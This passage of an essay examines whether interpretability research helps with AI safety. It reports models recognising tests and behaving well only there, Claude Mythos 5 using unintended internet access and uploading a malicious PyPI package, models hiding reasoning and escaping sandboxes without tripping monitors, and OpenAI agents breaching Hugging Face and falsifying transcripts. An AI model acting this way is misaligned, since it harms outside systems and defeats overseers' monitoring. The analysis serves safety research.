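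The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. This is the Volkswagen problem from the 2022 paper in a commercial model, and work on the model's internals partly overcame it. The method required no elaborate theory of the model, since the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is still difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from the loss of test awareness rather than from a side effect of altering the activations.

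In a companion post, a Google DeepMind team considers interpretability too incomplete and imprecise to prove that a model is aligned, since that would require ruling out every possible fault. The team prefers to ask why a model took a particular action. For example, if a model inserted a security flaw into important monitoring code, researchers could ask whether it was scheming or confused. Scheming would call for alarm and a thorough remedy, while confusion would call for much less. A developer who wants to raise the alarm also needs evidence that other people will accept.

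This approach leaves a gap in protection against existential risk, because an investigation of this kind starts from a suspicious action, and a model planning a treacherous turn might not take one until it is too late to stop it. The team's partial solution is to run probes continuously, which takes very little compute, and to investigate whatever they flag.

### What looking inside has added in practice

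In 2025 Anthropic staged an audit in which one group of researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and several other teams tried to identify it. Multiple teams succeeded, and Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. But the *AuditBench* results suggest that a team that succeeds with such tools may not have needed them. Implanted faults may also be unusually easy to find.

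In September 2026, Anthropic assessed behaviour that nobody had implanted. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a faulty configuration gave it to them. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had made an honest mistake.

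Most of the answer came from studying the model's behaviour. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. When the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that they might be, but its actions did not change significantly. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

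Anthropic then used two tools to compare the written reasoning with the activations. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in a paragraph of text. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word.

| Tool | What the researchers looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Signs that the environment was real, at actions where the reasoning called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) |
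| Template lens | Words of doubt such as "perhaps", in sentences that called it simulated | 11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text |

Both results suggest that the model had doubts it did not put into words. But the difference in the second row is small, and the autoencoder sometimes produces false descriptions. The autoencoder also found signs of rationalisation in 4 percent of the answers in which the model told questioners that its actions were harmless. In those answers the model argued that the environment was simulated, so a description such as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text.

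A comparison of replies from a second model, an internal research model, had a better control. In 210 replies, the model said that it would not attack real targets and then carried on with its task. The autoencoder found a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of these, and no reliable sign in the control replies, where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. With so few positive cases, the comparison is limited evidence about the model's motives.

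Anthropic calls the evidence from Mythos 5's internals inconclusive on its own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Its investigators still trust written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. So the internal tools supported a conclusion that behavioural experiments had largely established. Anthropic's audits before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe, which makes the goal of reliably detecting most problems by 2027 look far off.

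### Why written reasoning may not remain enough

Investigators may not be able to rely on models' written reasoning for much longer. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* with a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues call an AI agent monitorable to the extent that overseers can catch it when it does something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

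According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The tests do not show how often models leave content out without being told to.

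The institute also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, and the version tested lacked the usual safeguards.

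OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the trend will continue. Models that get better at predicting text in initial training can also solve more problems without written reasoning, and later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that larger and more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. OpenAI also mentions activations as another possible source of evidence.

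Activations are not yet a substitute. Most mechanistic methods analyse a single pass through the network, which produces one token, but an agent's decision may depend on thousands of tokens of reasoning. Google DeepMind considers bridging this gap an open research problem.

Investigators also need access to the model. In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated using about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not query the main model involved. METR also found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. Still, written reasoning might have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI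 said that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day earlier if it had been running.

According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted from focusing mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks to giving more weight to work that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring activations for misalignment that a model does not express in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction, which brings it closer to Nanda's position and to what Hendrycks and Hiscott had asked for.

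## Whether interpretability research also makes AI more capable

Understanding how a model works might help people build a stronger one. Interpretability research would add to existential risk if it did more to speed up the arrival of dangerous AI than to help people control it. Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a way to check whether safety research also makes AI more capable, and Hendrycks thinks that transparency research hardly does. Others disagree, and some point to models whose designers borrowed ideas from interpretability research.

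### Measuring safety and capabilities separately

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean broad abilities such as accuracy, reasoning and planning on ordinary tasks. They think these abilities have mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent model avoids more accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues a bad goal. An agent can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind. A safety score that rises only because a model has become more intelligent is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen.

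Under their rule, researchers measure a new method's effect on both a safety metric and a measure of general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Suppose model A refuses 60 percent of harmful requests and scores 70 percent on a general exam, and that in past models each extra point on the exam came with two extra points of refusals. Two teams then improve model A, one producing model B and the other model C.

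| Model | Harmful requests refused | Exam score | Refusals expected from the exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Model C refuses more harmful requests than the other models, but ordinary progress would have produced the same result. Model B beats the trend by 15 points and is no better at the exam, so Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the method behind it. They want safety research to at least improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and they suggest a more cautious standard of not raising capabilities at all.

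Hendrycks and Mazeika's real example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. Image models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to detect anomalies better, but on the trend they plot, even perfect accuracy would give an AUROC of only about 0.88. Some methods improve detection with little change in accuracy.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how closely common safety tests track capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among the researchers. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put the tests on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the direction p along which the models differed most. For a model with scores b,

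capabilities score = b · p

This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among the models. Among those the paper lists, it ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety test.

Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences largely measure capabilities. Scores correlated with general capabilities at 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversation questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40 percent as low. The result fits a warning in the 2022 paper that training a model on users' preferences can make it more intelligent,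 because users prefer smarter models. A company could then present a larger model as a safety advance, which is the practice that the title of Ren and colleagues' paper refers to.

A correlation between safety test scores and capabilities across models shows what a test tends to measure, but a particular method could still raise the score without changing capabilities. Researchers therefore have to measure both. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety tests would track capabilities, which is a reason to distrust conclusions about interpretability that rest on argument alone.

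### Why transparency seemed harmless in 2022

The rule applies to every problem on Hendrycks and Mazeika's list, and they make no special claim about transparency in their paper. But in the companion post, Woodside and Hendrycks write that transparency "currently is not having any impact on capabilities research".

According to the 2022 assessment, transparency research was harmless largely because it did not yet work. Its supposed insights had not helped anyone understand how to improve models or fix their weaknesses. A tool that met the 2022 standard, and let people predict a model's behaviour without testing it, would probably interest engineers as well as safety researchers. The assessment may therefore no longer hold if the field succeeds.

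Woodside and Hendrycks also use the word "transparency" narrowly. They acknowledge that some work on "understanding models better" may have the side effect of making AI more capable, but they do not count such work as transparency. Their example is the study of scaling laws, which describe how performance improves as developers use more data and computing power.

### The argument of 2023

In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the idea that capabilities work and alignment work go in different directions, saying "they're almost the same thing". Readers of the *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety* then debated how much safety researchers should worry that their work might also make AI more capable.

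One of them, who had done early work on training models with human feedback, thought that they worried too much. This critic granted that interpretability does not always have large externalities, but thought that they were often well above zero, above all when the research sheds real light on what a model is doing inside. Avoiding all such work would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. The critic proposed to value research roughly as

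value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

where X is the harm done by one unit of acceleration. A project that brings one unit of safety and no acceleration is worth 1. A project that brings ten units of safety and one of acceleration is worth 10 − X, so the harmless project is better only if X is greater than 9. The critic also guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent.

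A defender of the 2022 rule, quoting from the series of posts that includes Woodside and Hendrycks's, agreed that the balance is what ultimately matters. But researchers who try to calculate it for their own projects face great uncertainty, competition and the temptation to justify what they already want to do. The defender thought it safer for everyone to aim for externalities that are measurably close to zero, and cited InstructGPT as a warning. OpenAI's alignment team had trained this model with human feedback to follow instructions. The defender believed that this work made ChatGPT arrive sooner, and that ChatGPT drew Google and billions of dollars into the race. The critic attributed the excitement to OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar system earlier but used it quietly for research.

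The defender could not name a state-of-the-art model that interpretability had made more accurate. Part of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as a gain in capabilities. The critic included anything that makes AI products more valuable, and a model that stopped confidently stating falsehoods would be worth a great deal to a company like Google. The defender counted only broad abilities such as reasoning and planning, and thought that commercial value by itself hastens the danger very little compared with direct work on capabilities. Researchers can measure gains under the narrower definition, but it leaves out the revenue from a more trustworthy product, which the developer can spend on training a larger model. Neither side estimated the size of that effect.

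### Models that owe something to interpretability

During the argument, another commenter suggested that mechanistic interpretability might soon inspire better designs for AI models, and linked to a December 2022 paper that described one such design, called H3.

Most language models use attention, which compares each token with the other tokens in the text, so the computation for a text of n tokens grows with n². H3 uses state space layers, which pass along a compressed record of the text so far, and its computation grows with n log n. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens increases the computation 100-fold with attention and about 13-fold with H3. A model like H3 could handle much longer texts with the same amount of computation.

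H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research into induction heads, which are parts of an attention model that continue repeated patterns. If "Ms Alvarez" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Alvarez" more likely after the next "Ms". The H3 paper uses a simplified task of this sort, called associative recall, and follows Anthropic's account in sketching how two layers of attention can solve it. State space models had been poor at such tasks, so the sketch helped show what a replacement for attention would have to do. Hyena is a related architecture, and its designers also thanked researchers who had studied the mechanisms of attention models.

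Neither design replaced attention. Sceptics had expected this in 2023, because clever changes to a network's structure seldom keep their advantage once developers train much larger models. But Mamba, a better-known state space model, uses a simplified version of H3's basic unit, and companies such as AI21 have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. Interpretability research therefore contributed something to later systems, though it is unclear how much, since state space models also have other origins.

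Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives more examples. Potts, an interpretability researcher, presents them as points in the field's favour, in answer to the complaint that it does not improve models. The oldest contradicts the claim that no leading model owed its accuracy to interpretability. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a method for tracing what a network responds to and used it to find a state-of-the-art ImageNet classifier. In a recent example, image models had been storing general information in the activations for unimportant background patches. The models improved when researchers gave them a few blank tokens, called registers, to store this information instead.

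Potts also gives the field partial credit for the long context windows of current language models. Early models marked each word's position in the text with an absolute number. Researchers studied the limits of this scheme and the representations that models learned, and found ways to encode position that worked for much longer texts. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", and much of it is general study of models, which Woodside and Hendrycks chose not to count as transparency. But even their narrow definition would include the work of Zeiler and Fergus and the research on induction heads. "Not having any impact" was too strong a description of the field's whole history, but researchers can point to only a few effects.

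The rule also depends on how much safety gained, and Potts is less confident about that. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users to an extreme degree. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt, without using any circuit or feature. In August 2025, Potts had no safety success to report. A modest one came soon afterwards, when Anthropic used a steering vector to counter Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Potts nevertheless advises the field to seek more "concrete wins" in improving models and to "diversify away from AI safety". If researchers follow that advice, the field's capabilities externalities will probably grow.

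Some safety researchers consider the field harmful on balance. They reason that any advance in interpretability can serve either safety or capabilities, and that improving capabilities is easier and has far more people working on it. But that argument overlooks diminishing returns. If developers have many ways to make models more capable and almost none to make them safe, the same discovery could matter much more for safety. Whether it does depends on what the discovery is about. Research on how a model represents deception or its own goals is less useful for designing a faster architecture than research on how attention retrieves information. Some researchers have proposed sharing findings like those about attention only within a trusted network. Opponents reply that restricting publication would damage a young field that still has much to learn.

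### Applying the rule to representation engineering

In the x-risk sheet at the end of the representation engineering paper, Zou and colleagues argue that their own work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way", because the underlying model is fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour.

This is convincing for reading, since a lie detector doesn't change the model. Steering changes what the model writes, so its effect on capabilities needs to be measured. One experiment in the paper comes close to the two measurements that the rule requires. Zou and colleagues took a model that could complete more than 90 percent of a set of famous quotations word for word, and subtracted a direction associated with memorisation. The model then recited the quotations much less often, while its accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2 to 96.2 percent. Lu and colleagues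 also checked that activation capping did not reduce capabilities. However, such checks mainly guard against making a model worse, while the rule is about making it better.

The gain on TruthfulQA is harder to classify. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its beliefs are correct, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it reports what it internally represents as true. They regard accuracy as a capability and recommend that safety researchers work on the other two.

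The contrast vector that produced the gain taught the model no new facts, which favours calling the gain an improvement in honesty. Yet users get more correct answers than before, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy on ordinary questions as part of general capabilities. Woodside and Hendrycks had already warned that lie detection could "uncover hidden knowledge in models" and so make more advanced abilities available. They suggested working with a model's concept of truth rather than querying its knowledge. Zou and colleagues did some of both, since they also used LAT to judge answers in ordinary tests of science, common sense and reading comprehension.

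Researchers could help settle the matter by applying the same contrast vector to exam questions whose wrong answers are not popular myths. If accuracy on these questions hardly changed, the gain on TruthfulQA would look like an improvement in honesty. If accuracy rose about as much as it did on TruthfulQA, the method would have brought out ability that the model was not using, which would be a capabilities externality under the 2022 rule.

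The x-risk sheet also asks researchers how their work could hasten the danger. Zou and colleagues answer that people may become less concerned about deceptive alignment, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss a similar objection, that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads to earlier release. They thought this less pressing in 2022, when many companies had no credible safety effort, but wanted the field to guard against it later. The danger is greatest when the reassurance is unfounded. A developer who trusted a detector as easily misled as the original honesty direction might release a deceptive model sooner than a developer with no detector.
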